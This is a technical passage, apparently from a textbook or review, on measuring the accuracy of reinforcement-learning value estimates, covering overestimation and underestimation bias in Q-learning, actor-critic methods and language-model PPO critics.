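A critic may appear inaccurate because the tester calculates a different quantity from the one it predicts. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a protocol that avoids some of these mismatches. Their method, Adaptively Calibrated Critics, compares recent returns with predictions during training and adjusts the training targets up or down accordingly. To test whether this made the values more accurate, they recorded the critic's estimate for each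 state-action pair when the agent encountered it, before the critic had trained on that pair, and compared the estimate with the discounted return at the end of the episode.

Dorka and colleagues use a simulator that stops any episode that reaches 1,000 steps, but their critic learns to predict returns as if the episode continued. A return cut off at the limit is therefore too small to compare with the prediction. They drop the last 100 state-action pairs of an episode if the time limit ended it, and keep them if it ended for another reason, such as a fall.

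Dropping the last 100 steps reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the correct value without a time limit is 100. At 100 steps before the limit, the recorded return is only 63, so an exact critic appears to be 37 too high. Averaged over a full episode, the recorded return falls short of the value by about 10%, or 4% if the last 100 steps are dropped. Keeping the shortfall below 1% in every recorded state would require dropping about 460 steps. A better solution is to let test runs continue past the limit. However, if the critic learned to treat the limit as a real ending, the shorter return is the right comparison.

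Dorka and colleagues divide the absolute error by the absolute return and average the result over the last 1,000 pairs of estimates and returns. Averaged over six tasks, their method had a lower error by this measure than versions with a fixed correction. Absolute errors cannot cancel, but they do not show whether estimates are too high or too low. The division fails if a return is zero, as it is after every failure in a task that rewards only success. Their agent keeps learning during the episode, so the policy changes between the prediction and the end of the episode. This is acceptable for monitoring training, but a test of a finished robot should freeze the policy.

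Their protocol leaves several other mismatches to watch for:

- **Clipped rewards.** DQN replaces every positive game reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training. Three hits worth 200 points each add up to 600 points on the screen, but only 3 in the units of the critic, before discounting. Similarly, the final score is usually an undiscounted sum. An agent that earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps scores 1,000, while its value at the start is 100 if $\gamma = 0.99$.
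- **Exploration noise.** Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy without exploration. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps, and the agent makes a fatal random move with a probability of 5% at each step. It succeeds 60% of the time, so a correct value of 1 for the policy without noise looks 0.4 too high. The test policy has to be the one the value describes, and for an explanation it should also be the one the robot will use.
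- **Entropy bonuses.** Soft Actor-Critic, on which both REDQ and the method of Dorka and colleagues build, adds a bonus for randomness in the policy to the reward, and its critic predicts rewards and bonuses together. If the bonus averages 0.2 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds about 20 to the value in a long task. (With continuous actions the bonus can also be negative.) Chen and colleagues define bias relative to the ordinary discounted return, so their measured bias includes this difference. To test the critic's accuracy, one should add the same bonuses to the returns. To predict success, one needs a critic trained without them.

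The choice of runs can also distort the result. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks while a person took over whenever it went wrong. It compared Q-values with returns on the clumsy stretches before a takeover, but only in episodes that eventually succeeded. The bias was between +0.02 and +0.11 for the older training method and between −0.04 and −0.15 for the paper's own method. The paper uses the returns only as a diagnostic reference, which is sensible because even a calibrated critic would have a negative bias among successes. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time, a calibrated prediction is 0.7, which is 0.3 too low in every successful run and 0.7 too high in every failed one. A negative bias among successes therefore can't show that the estimates are too low overall.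 The person also helped the robot succeed in these episodes, so the returns don't measure the robot's policy alone.

### Testing the actions the agent rejects

In ordinary play, an agent tests its value estimates only for the actions it takes. If it always goes right in the kitchen, there are no returns to compare with its estimate for going left, which could be any number below the estimate for right. This matters when a person asks why the robot did not go left, because the answer compares the two estimates and only one has been tested. Underestimates can also persist, because the agent may never try a good action that it underestimates. It tends to take actions it overestimates, and then it sees that the returns are lower than expected.

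A *forced-action test* estimates the return of an action the agent rejected. The tester saves a state, makes the agent take the rejected action once, and then lets the policy choose every later action. The average return over many such continuations estimates $Q_\pi(s,a)$ for that action, because a Q-value is defined as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterward.

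The tester must force the action only once, then let the policy continue. In the column of three cells with the goal below, the best policy always goes down. If the tester forces one step up from the middle cell, the agent then goes back down and reaches the goal on the fourth step, for a return of 0.73 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the tester forces "up" at every step, the agent never reaches the goal and the return is 0. That return belongs to a different policy, so the tester cannot use it to check whether 0.73 was right.

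Comparing two actions takes more runs than measuring one, since both averages are noisy. In the kitchen, the critic predicted a success chance of 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, while the true chances were 0.5 and 0.4. With 20 continuations for each action, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of 0.16, which is too large to reliably detect the true difference of 0.1. With 256 continuations each, the standard error is 0.04, and the test will usually show that left is better. For 100 states with four actions each, 256 continuations per action require 102,400 runs. That is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot, where a forced action may also be dangerous.

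Random exploration gives some evidence about rejected actions without extra work. However, the agent keeps exploring after it takes such an action, so the return reflects the noisy policy. The tester can still start from these moments and switch exploration off after the first action.

### Why a small Bellman error does not show correct values

Developers often monitor a quantity that needs no complete runs. The *Bellman error* of a state-action pair is the gap between the critic's prediction and the expected reward plus the discounted next prediction. Fujimoto and colleagues show how it relates to the value error, $\Delta = \hat Q - Q_\pi$. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so they cancel, and what remains is

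$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\Delta(s',a')\,].$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the Bellman error is small whenever the value error changes little from one step to the next, even if the value error itself is large.

That is why the critic that was always 1 too high had a Bellman error of only 0.01 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A critic that is 1 too high or 1 too low at random has an expected absolute Bellman error of 1. A critic with a constant error would have to be 100 too high everywhere to have the same Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the average absolute Bellman error is 1, measured along the policy's own runs, the average absolute error of the value estimates can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

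In the benchmark experiments mentioned earlier, they took finished policies for five simulated bodies and trained critics to predict their returns, with data from either the policy itself or increasingly noisy versions of it. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, reduces the Bellman error directly. The iterative method, fitted Q-evaluation, takes its targets from a frozen copy of the critic, as DQN does. The simulator and the policies involve no chance, so a single run from a state gives its true return without sampling error. The results for Humanoid show the pattern:

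| Training data | Bellman error, direct method | Value error, direct method | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own runs | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value. At the highest noise level, the direct method's Bellman error is almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error is six times larger. As the data get noisier, the direct method's Bellman error falls while its value error rises from 6% to more than 60%. In every row, choosing the critic with the lower Bellman error would mean choosing the one with less accurate value estimates.

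Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among critics trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own runs. A developer can therefore use Bellman error to track progress within one training method, but not to compare methods or to judge whether a predicted 0.7 should be 0.6. Fitted Q-evaluation produced the more accurate critics, but its training loss was no better than Bellman error as a guide to value error.

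### Checking from logged data

Sometimes nobody can run the policy to test it, for instance when it is a proposed treatment rule and the only records come from doctors who followed other rules. Records that happen to match the new policy throughout quickly become rare as the number of steps grows. If the doctors chose the policy's action 80% of the time at each step, only about one record in 70,000 would match it for 50 steps.

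Van der Laan and Kallus therefore test one step at a time, by estimating the Bellman calibration error. For each logged step they need the target $R + \gamma \hat V(S')$ that the new policy would have produced on average, although the recorded action came from the old policy, $b$. There are two simple ways to estimate it. One gives each record a weight $w = \pi(A \mid S)/b(A \mid S)$, so that actions the new policy prefers count for more. The other fits a model $\hat q(s,a)$ of the average target for each action and averages it over the new policy's choices. A *doubly robust* target combines them:

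$$\hat Y = \sum_a \pi(a \mid S)\,\hat q(S,a) \;+\; \hat w\,[\,R + \gamma \hat V(S') - \hat q(S,A)\,].$$

The first term is the model's estimate, and the second uses the recorded outcomes to correct the model's errors. The result is right on average if either the weights or the model is right.

A small example shows why. In some state, the average target is 0.4 for going left and 0.8 for going right. The new policy chooses each half the time, so the correct average is 0.6. The old policy went left 80% of the time, so a plain average of the log gives 0.48. Now suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.5 for both actions. The correct weights are 0.625 for left and 2.5 for right, and the doubly robust average is

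$$0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.625 \times (0.4 - 0.5) + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.6.$$

If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average to zero and the estimate is again 0.6. If both are wrong, for example because the model predicts 0.5 for both actions and all weights are set to 1, the estimate is 0.48. The bias depends on the product of the model's error and the weights' error, so it is small if the model and the weights are both fairly accurate.

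To turn these targets into a calibration error, one could average them in each group, subtract the prediction and square the gap. But squaring turns noise into apparent miscalibration. Van der Laan and Kallus avoid this by multiplying two gaps instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\hat Y_i - \hat V(S_i)\big)\big(\hat m_{-i} - \hat V(S_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat m_{-i}$ is the average target for cases with similar predictions, estimated without case $i$. The noise in case $i$ then affects only one of the two factors, so it averages out instead of adding up. The same idea works for real returns. In the table of ten runs, squaring the gaps in the two halves gives 0.065, but the leave-one-out version gives −0.006. The true quantity cannot be negative, so the estimate is effectively zero. The ten runs therefore provide no evidence that this critic is miscalibrated.

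The method requires overlap, meaning that the old policy must have taken the relevant actions often enough. If it took an action 1% of the time and the new policy always takes it, each record of that action gets a weight of 100, and a few records determine the result. If the old policy never took the action, weighting can't help, and the estimate depends entirely on the model. In their simulations, van der Laan and Kallus cap the weights at 20, which limits the noise but can introduce bias. Their guarantees also require independent transitions, bounded rewards and weights, and a critic and auxiliary models trained on data separate from the test sample. Even a perfect estimate measures only Bellman calibration error, so a critic can have zero error and still mispredict returns, like the one in the example with states A, B, X and Y.

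Q-values allow a simpler check without weights. Because the prediction already includes the first action, the tester can keep the logged action and average only over the new policy's next action. Van der Laan and Kallus used this method for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, because the logs overlapped poorly with several of the eleven test policies. They used 60% of the logged runs to train the critic, 20% to fit a correction and 20% to test it. The best correction reduced the estimated Bellman calibration error by 23%, but it reduced the error in the policies' predicted overall return by only about 2%.

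## Why learned Q-values come out too high, and sometimes too low

Q-learning tends to overestimate because its training target contains a maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true value of 0.5, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 only when both errors are negative, so it averages 0.55. Researchers call this overestimation *maximisation bias*.

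In general, if each estimate is $\hat Q(a) = Q(a) + \epsilon_a$ and the errors average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a Q(a).$$

Taking the maximum adds no bias if one action is better than the rest by too much for the errors to change which one looks best. The maximum is then always that action's estimate, and its error averages out. The bias is therefore largest in states where the choice of action hardly matters.

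### The bias in a single maximum

Van Hasselt and colleagues calculate the bias for $m$ equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$. The largest error is below $x$ only if all $m$ errors are, which has probability $\left(\frac{1+x}{2}\right)^m$. From this they get an average largest error of

$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

For ten actions the bias is 9/11, or 0.82. Ten random points divide the interval into eleven gaps with an average length of 2/11, so the highest point lies on average 2/11 below the top. With two actions the bias is 0.33, and with the 18 actions of an Atari joystick it is 0.89.

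Thrun and Schwartz had published the corresponding bound in 1993. If there are $m$ actions and the errors are uniform on $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, each training target is too high by at most $\gamma\epsilon\frac{m-1}{m+1}$. The factor $\gamma$ appears because the target discounts the next state's value. With ten actions, errors of up to 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 0.08.

Both results assume independent random errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove a lower bound that needs no such assumption. Take a state where all $m$ actions have the same true value $V$, and let the errors sum to zero, with an average square of $C > 0$. Then

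$$\max_a \hat Q(a) \;\ge\; V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

To prove this by contradiction, let $b$ be the square root and suppose every error is smaller than $b$. Because the errors sum to zero and are not all zero, at most $m-1$ of them are positive. If $n$ are positive, their sum is less than $nb$, so the negative errors also sum to less than $nb$ in absolute value. The squares of the positive errors then total less than $nb^2$, and those of the negative errors total less than $n^2b^2$. The sum of all the squares is therefore less than $n(n+1)b^2$, which is at most $m(m-1)b^2 = mC$. But the squares total exactly $mC$ by assumption, so at least one error must be at least $b$.

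The bound is exact when, for example, the estimates for nine of ten actions are 0.1 too high and the tenth is 0.9 too low. Only such lopsided errors keep the maximum this low, so the bound shrinks as $m$ grows even though the typical bias increases. The theorem matters mainly because it covers errors from any source, including those of a neural network in a game without randomness.

In an example from the same paper, the bias appears even without noise. Ten actions share one true value curve, and each action gets its own polynomial, fitted to exact values at sampled states. Each action's sample lacks a different pair of neighbouring states, so the polynomials err in different places and their maximum lies above the true curve almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials pass through every sampled point but are less accurate between the points. A larger network therefore won't necessarily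 prevent the bias.

More experience does reduce it, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, study a small task in which the agent first goes left or right for no reward and then picks one of $k$ actions with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation $\sigma$. After $N$ tries of each action, the value of the first step is too high by at least

$$\gamma\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log_2 k}{\pi N}}.$$

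With ten actions, $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the excess is at least 0.10 after 100 tries of each action and at least 0.01 after 10,000, so reducing this minimum tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

### How bootstrapping multiplies a small excess

Each target contains the maximum from the next state, whose estimates were trained on targets with maxima of their own. Suppose every maximum adds an excess $e$, and let $B$ be the bias that the estimates already have. One more round of training changes it to $\gamma(B + e)$. The bias stops growing when $B = \gamma(B+e)$, which gives

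$$B = \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 0.01 per step builds up to a bias of 0.99, which is enough to make a hopeless task look almost certain to succeed. If the excess per step reaches Thrun and Schwartz's limit for ten actions and errors of 0.1, the bias settles at about 8.

This is the limit for a task that never ends. If episodes end, the last step has no next maximum, so the bias depends on how many decisions remain. With the same excess of 0.01, the bias is 0.09 when ten maxima remain and 0.63 when a hundred do. The calculation assumes that the excess is the same in every state and that training has run long enough for it to spread, so for a real network it gives only an order of magnitude.

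### What researchers measured on Atari games

In 2015 nobody knew whether these errors occurred in large networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues regarded Atari as a favourable test for DQN because the games were deterministic and the network was flexible. They trained DQN on 49 games for 200 million frames each, and showed detailed results for six games with six random seeds. At regular intervals during training, they averaged the network's highest Q-value at each step over 125,000 steps of play. To get the true values, they ran the best policy from each training run for several episodes and averaged the discounted return from every state it visited.

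DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that the graphs need a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. The comparison probably understates the overestimation in those games, because it measures the current network's estimates against the returns of the best policy found at any time, and the current policy is presumably worse after the scores collapse.

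The remedy, Double DQN, changes one term of the target. DQN lets its frozen copy of the network both pick the next action and evaluate it. Double DQN picks with the current network and evaluates with the frozen copy:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{frozen}}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\text{current}}(s',a')\big).$$

If the current network overrates an action by chance, the action's value then comes from a network that may not share the error. In the six games shown in detail, the estimates came much closer to the true values. The median score over 49 games also rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, with settings tuned for DQN. Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, but scores fell in some games, including Centipede, from 63% to 21%.

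Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation, because the frozen copy is an earlier version of the same network. Immediately after each refresh the two are identical, so Double DQN briefly becomes ordinary Q-learning. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured the remaining overestimation on 57 Atari games with five seeds each. They compared average predictions with average discounted returns under nearly greedy play, with rewards clipped as in training. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward.

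Their own method trains two Q-functions, each on different samples from the replay memory. Each function picks the actions for its own targets, and the other function estimates their values. In the standard version, the two functions share every layer except the output layer. This version lowered the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates dropped further and were often too low.

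Nagarajan and colleagues' method updates the network half as often as Double DQN, so they also checked whether fewer updates explained the improvement. When they doubled the update rate in eleven games, overestimation was still lower than with Double DQN.

### Estimates that raise themselves

Bootstrapping can inflate values even without a maximum. In a minimal example, a network with one parameter, $\theta$, predicts $\theta$ for one state and $2\theta$ for the next. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. If training replays only the step from the first state to the second, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the first state is $1.8\theta$ and the error is $0.8\theta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a positive $\theta$ grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 updates. A negative $\theta$ becomes more negative at the same rate. If training also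 included the step from the second state to the end of the episode, that step's target of zero would pull $\theta$ back towards zero.

The combination of bootstrapping, a network that generalises between states, and data that do not match the policy's own visits is known as the deadly triad. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues tested its effects on variants of DQN in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018). Clipped Atari rewards are at most 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no return can exceed 100, and any estimate above 100 is too high. Such estimates were most common in Q-learning without a frozen copy of the network and least common in Double DQN, while unbounded growth was rare. A variant that reversed Double DQN's roles, picking actions with the frozen copy and evaluating them with the current network, was less stable than either DQN or Double DQN.

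The 2015 study had already argued that the collapse in Asterix and Wizard of Wor came from maximisation bias rather than this general instability, since Double DQN learned stably in the same games. This is good evidence that the bias contributed, but it does not completely separate the two causes, because overestimation from taking the maximum can also set off the kind of growth just described.

Another feedback loop may raise Q-values after a reward. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a Q-network usually has one output per action, on top of features shared by all states. Suppose the agent moves left in the game Alien and earns a reward. Training raises the value of "left" in that state and also in the next state, which looks almost the same on screen. "Left"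 is then likely to have the highest value in the next state, which raises the target for the first state, and the cycle repeats. If the network treated the two states as one, the value would rise to $r/(1-\gamma)$. For a single reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100, as if the agent earned the reward at every step forever.

As evidence, they counted how often the next action with the highest estimated value was the same as the action just taken, in batches of 32 transitions from Alien. The count stayed well above two per batch, which is about what 18 equally likely actions would give. But the player in Alien runs along corridors, where repeating an action is often correct, so the count alone doesn't show that the values were too high. They also prevented the target from reusing the rewarded action, which clearly improved scores in Alien but made little difference or did slight harm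 in Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout. This restriction can also introduce an error, because it makes the target too low whenever repeating the action is best.

### When an actor or a team does the maximising

When actions are continuous, as with a robot arm's joint movements, an agent cannot compare them all, so the critic's target usually has no explicit maximum. The actor approximates the maximum by learning to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. Some of these values are high only because the critic overestimates them, and the critic's next targets then include those overestimates.

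In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced the algorithm TD3 in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. On simulated walking robots, they compared a standard actor-critic agent's average value estimate with the average discounted return of its current policy, and found clear overestimation. Double DQN's remedy did little here, because the actor changes slowly and the current and frozen critics stay too similar. TD3 trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target for both. Soft Actor-Critic also uses this method, called clipped double Q-learning. Nagarajan and colleagues stress that it differs greatly from the original double Q-learning, because both critics learn from the same data, towards the same target, for the same action.

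Teams of agents face a maximum over far more options. If ten agents have ten actions each, there are $10^{10}$ joint actions. In the *QSIM* paper, Li and colleagues prove that with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln|A|},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $|A|$ the number of actions each has. For ten actions this is $2.1\sigma$ with one agent and $6.8\sigma$ with ten. This is an upper limit, and the assumption of independence is doubtful in practice. Methods such as QMIX build the joint value from one small estimate per agent, so joint actions that differ in one agent's move share most of their error. That does not make the bias harmless. If the joint value were a plain sum of the agents' estimates, each agent's maximum would contribute its own excess, and the total would grow in proportion to the number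 of agents.

On several difficult StarCraft maps, QMIX's estimates rose well above the returns the team obtained, and the gap grew during training. QSIM replaces the best joint action in the target with a weighted average over joint actions that differ from it in at most one agent's action, giving more weight to those with similar effects to the best one. QSIM's estimation error was smaller than QMIX's, and the median win rate on the map MMM2 rose from 38% to 76%. The method's theorem guarantees only that the new target is no higher than the old one. Including inferior actions in the average would lower the target even if the original estimate were exact, so the method can overcorrect.

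### How corrections push values too low

The double method can give values that are too low. Suppose the true values of two actions are 0.6 and 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates averages 0.625, which is above the true maximum of 0.6. The double method chooses the action with the larger estimate, then takes that action's value from a second, independent set of estimates. This averages 0.575, because the method chooses the worse action a quarter of the time, and the second estimate of that action averages 0.5.

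Whether the double estimate of 0.575 is an error depends on which policy it is meant to describe. It is too low for an agent that always takes the better action. But an agent that acts on the first set of estimates takes the worse action a quarter of the time, and its average reward is 0.575. For a single decision, the double estimate is therefore correct for this agent, which is the one a listener would want to hear about. The match no longer holds with repeated bootstrapping, because the two sets of estimates train on each other's values and together determine which experience the agent collects.

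The smaller of two estimates behaves differently. For one fixed action with errors uniform on $[-1,1]$, it is too low by 0.33 on average. When the agent also searches for the best-looking action, the two effects compete. The following averages, calculated for illustration, show the error in one maximum before any bootstrapping:

| How the target gets its value | One clearly best action | Two equal actions | Ten equal actions |
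|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate picks and evaluates | 0 | +0.33 | +0.82 |
| One picks, an independent one evaluates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One picks, the smaller of two evaluates | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Highest of the smaller estimates | −0.33 | −0.07 | +0.46 |

In the last row, the agent takes the smaller of two estimates for each action and then picks the action with the highest result. This underestimates the value where one action is clearly better than the rest and overestimates it where ten are equally good, so one algorithm can err in both directions within a single task. Negative errors also compound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of −0.33 per step would accumulate to −33.

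A simple simulation shows the errors after bootstrapping. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, use a task with one state that never ends. Each action, or arm, gives random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the true value of every arm is 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the highest learned value, averaged over 1,000 runs, was:

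| Method | 20 arms | 40 arms | 60 arms | 80 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +24.6 | +32.8 | +36.7 | +39.6 |
| Double Q-learning | −27.4 | −40.2 | −48.9 | −53.5 |
| Smaller of two tables | +4.5 | +8.5 | +10.8 | +12.2 |

A value of 24.6 means expecting an average reward of 1.2 at every step from arms whose true average reward is zero. Double Q-learning had a larger error than ordinary Q-learning in every column. Because all arms are equally good, a single double estimate would have had no bias. The large negative values must therefore come from repeated learning, in which each Q-table is used to update the other and both affect which arms are sampled. Taking the smaller of the two Q-tables' values left a positive bias, as expected from the last row of the previous table when many actions are equally good.

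In Liu and colleagues' experiments on real robots, the older training method already used the smaller of two critics' estimates, yet its estimates were still slightly above the returns. Those returns came only from successful episodes with human help. Both conditions should make the returns higher than the robot would achieve alone, so the gap is fairly strong evidence of overestimation.

Their correction starts when a person takes over from the robot. If the critic assigns a higher value to the robot's intended action than to the person's action, the method subtracts the difference from the targets for the clumsy steps before the takeover, with the largest reductions just before it. The bias on these steps then turned negative, although a negative bias among successes is only weak evidence of underestimation. The average success rate over the five tasks rose from 58% to 82.5%. The assembly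 task improved most, from 10% to 62.5%, and also had the most negative bias. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as better suited to suppressing overestimation than to fine-grained calibration.

Some methods make values low on purpose. An agent that learns *offline*, from a fixed log, cannot try an action and discover that it has overrated it, so its errors about rarely logged actions never meet a correction. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, therefore adds a penalty to training. It pushes down the values of actions that the new policy prefers and pushes up those of actions in the log. If $y(s,a)$ is the ordinary target, $\pi$ the new policy, $b$ the policy that produced the log and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty, one exact round of training gives

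$$\hat Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the new policy always takes an action that appears 20% of the time in the log. The penalty is then $4\alpha$ at every step. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and ten decisions to go, the value falls by about 0.38, so a true success chance of 0.7 becomes an estimate of 0.32. The designer chooses $\alpha$ to get a good policy, and nothing in that choice ties the result to the real success rate. An underestimate of this kind is useful as a cautious bound but misleading as a stated percentage. (Cal-QL, one of the remedies discussed later, limits how far such values can fall.)

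### Is overestimation harmless if the order is right?

Overestimation does not always do visible harm. If it raises the values of all actions by the same amount, the agent's choices stay the same. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values. Some optimism can even help, because an agent that overrates unfamiliar actions will try them.

However, maximisation bias rarely shifts all estimates equally. The shift depends on the noise, the number of similar actions and the number of decisions still to come. Suppose, as before, that each maximum adds 0.01, and that the agent must choose between two routes. The short route has a true value of 0.60 and ten decisions left, and the long one has a true value of 0.30 and a hundred decisions left. Their estimates settle at about 0.69 and 0.93, so the agent takes the worse route even though the excess per decision is the same on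 both.

In the two-sided task in *ADDQ*, noise has the same effect. Suppose going left leads to a certain reward of 0.02, and going right leads to ten actions, each with an average reward of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. After 100 tries of each action, Döring and colleagues' bound implies that the average estimate for going right is at least 0.08, compared with 0.02 for going left. Q-learning will therefore usually go right, where it loses reward on average. Double Q-learning can make the opposite error and underestimate a good option.

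Döring and colleagues therefore mix the two methods locally. Their agent predicts a distribution of returns for each action and compares the spreads. For actions with an unusually wide spread, the target relies mainly on the second estimator, as in double Q-learning. For actions with a narrow spread, it relies mainly on the first. In a grid world with a noisy region and a decoy goal, the total bias was much smaller than with either method alone. In simulated locomotion, however, the mixture did clearly worse than the smaller-of-two rule.

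Overestimation is also hard to justify as optimism that helps exploration. Methods that explore well give a bonus to actions the agent has not tried. Maximisation bias appears after the agent has updated an estimate, so it can make the agent confident about an action it has already tried and should abandon.

A smaller bias does not ensure better play. Nagarajan and colleagues found that two separate networks reduced overestimation more than shared layers did, but improved on Double DQN's typical score by only 23%, compared with 31% for shared layers. Giving each separate network its own replay memory lowered the estimates further and hurt performance substantially. Scores also depend on how well the network learns from its data, and making the two estimates more independent can make each of them worse.

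Even a uniform shift in the estimates matters when an agent states them as probabilities. An agent that adds 0.2 to every estimate will still choose the same actions, but it will report a 70% chance to its user as 90%.

### What determines the direction of the error

The same algorithm can produce values that are too high or too low, depending on its settings and the task. In the simulation with equal arms, Li, Tan and colleagues also tested a method that moves gradually between the two extremes. It takes the $K$ arms with the highest values in one table, then uses the highest value among those arms in the other table. With 40 arms, the highest value was −20.1 for $K = 2$, −2.4 for $K = 4$, +3.9 for $K = 5$ and +15.3 for $K = 8$. The best $K$ was about 3 for 20 arms and 6 for 80 arms, so a setting tuned on one task could give values that are too high or too low on another.

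The errors grow when rewards are noisier. With 40 arms, raising the standard deviation of the rewards from 5 to 20 moved Q-learning's error from +16 to +65 and double Q-learning's from −20 to −80.

The bias also changes during training. A new network typically predicts values near zero, so in a game with positive rewards it starts by underestimating, regardless of how its target is computed. The estimates rise as bootstrapping spreads rewards backwards, and they may overshoot the true values. After that, more data shrink the bias in simple tasks, but in the StarCraft experiments QMIX's overestimation kept growing. Someone who measures a critic's bias at one point in training therefore can't subtract the same amount later, let alone in another task.

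## Critics whose output should be a success probability

Language models trained on whether their answers are right or wrong almost exactly meet the conditions for a value to equal a probability of success. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the problem plus what the model has written so far. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Usually there are no other rewards and no discounting, so the critic's output for an unfinished answer should be, without any conversion, the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

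These critics are also unusually easy to test, because a tester can run fresh continuations from a state by giving the model the same text again. All the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

Most of these critics are used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. PPO estimates each token's *advantage* as the difference between the answer's outcome and the critic's prediction, and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. The critic is typically a second language model whose last layer outputs a single number. In a common setting, it is trained to predict the final outcome without bootstrapping.

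### A critic tested with 256 continuations per step

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. It split the model's answers into reasoning steps and sampled 256 continuations from each step to estimate a reference value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to 65% during training.

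Even a perfect critic would score below 100% on this test, because the success rate it is compared with is estimated from 256 continuations. When the true chance of success is 0.5, that estimate has a standard error of 0.031 and falls within 0.05 of the true value about 89% of the time. When the true chance is 0.9, it does so 99% of the time. Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall.

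Kazemnejad and colleagues propose replacing the critic with the average outcome of a few continuations, nine by default. These averages were within 0.05 of the reference value in 70–90% of cases. An average of nine continuations can't come that close to a true success probability of one half, since the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. The averages can be this accurate only if most states are nearly decided, with true probabilities close to 0 or 1. Many of the critic's errors must therefore be on states that should be easy to evaluate. The critic often gave high values to states from which the model almost always failed, and low values to states from which the model almost always succeeded.

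The critic also ranked steps poorly. Given five possible next steps, it picked the one with the highest reference value at close to the chance rate of 20% for most of training. Averages over continuations picked that step far more often, so the critic missed real differences between steps. Some of its errors may still reflect sampling noise in the reference values, because many steps hardly change the chance of success.

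The critics' errors were not apparent from their *explained variance*, a standard measure of how well predictions fit, which was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on this measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if its predictions hardly respond to individual steps. The critics' errors also grew towards the end of an answer, whereas the averages over continuations became more accurate there. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps vary more.

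### Values that barely change within an answer

A critic that mainly separates easy problems from hard ones should do about as well as a predictor that ignores the unfinished answer. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hista and Numca* with their State Value Estimation Benchmark, which contains about 5,000 unfinished answers to 1,000 mathematics problems. They trained PPO critics on answers from a frozen model with 1.5 billion parameters, then compared the critics' predictions with success rates over 20 continuations of each unfinished answer. The predictor used for comparison gives every unfinished answer to a problem the same value, the success rate of 40 complete answers to that problem. GRPO, a popular training method without a critic, uses this kind of group average in place of a value estimate.

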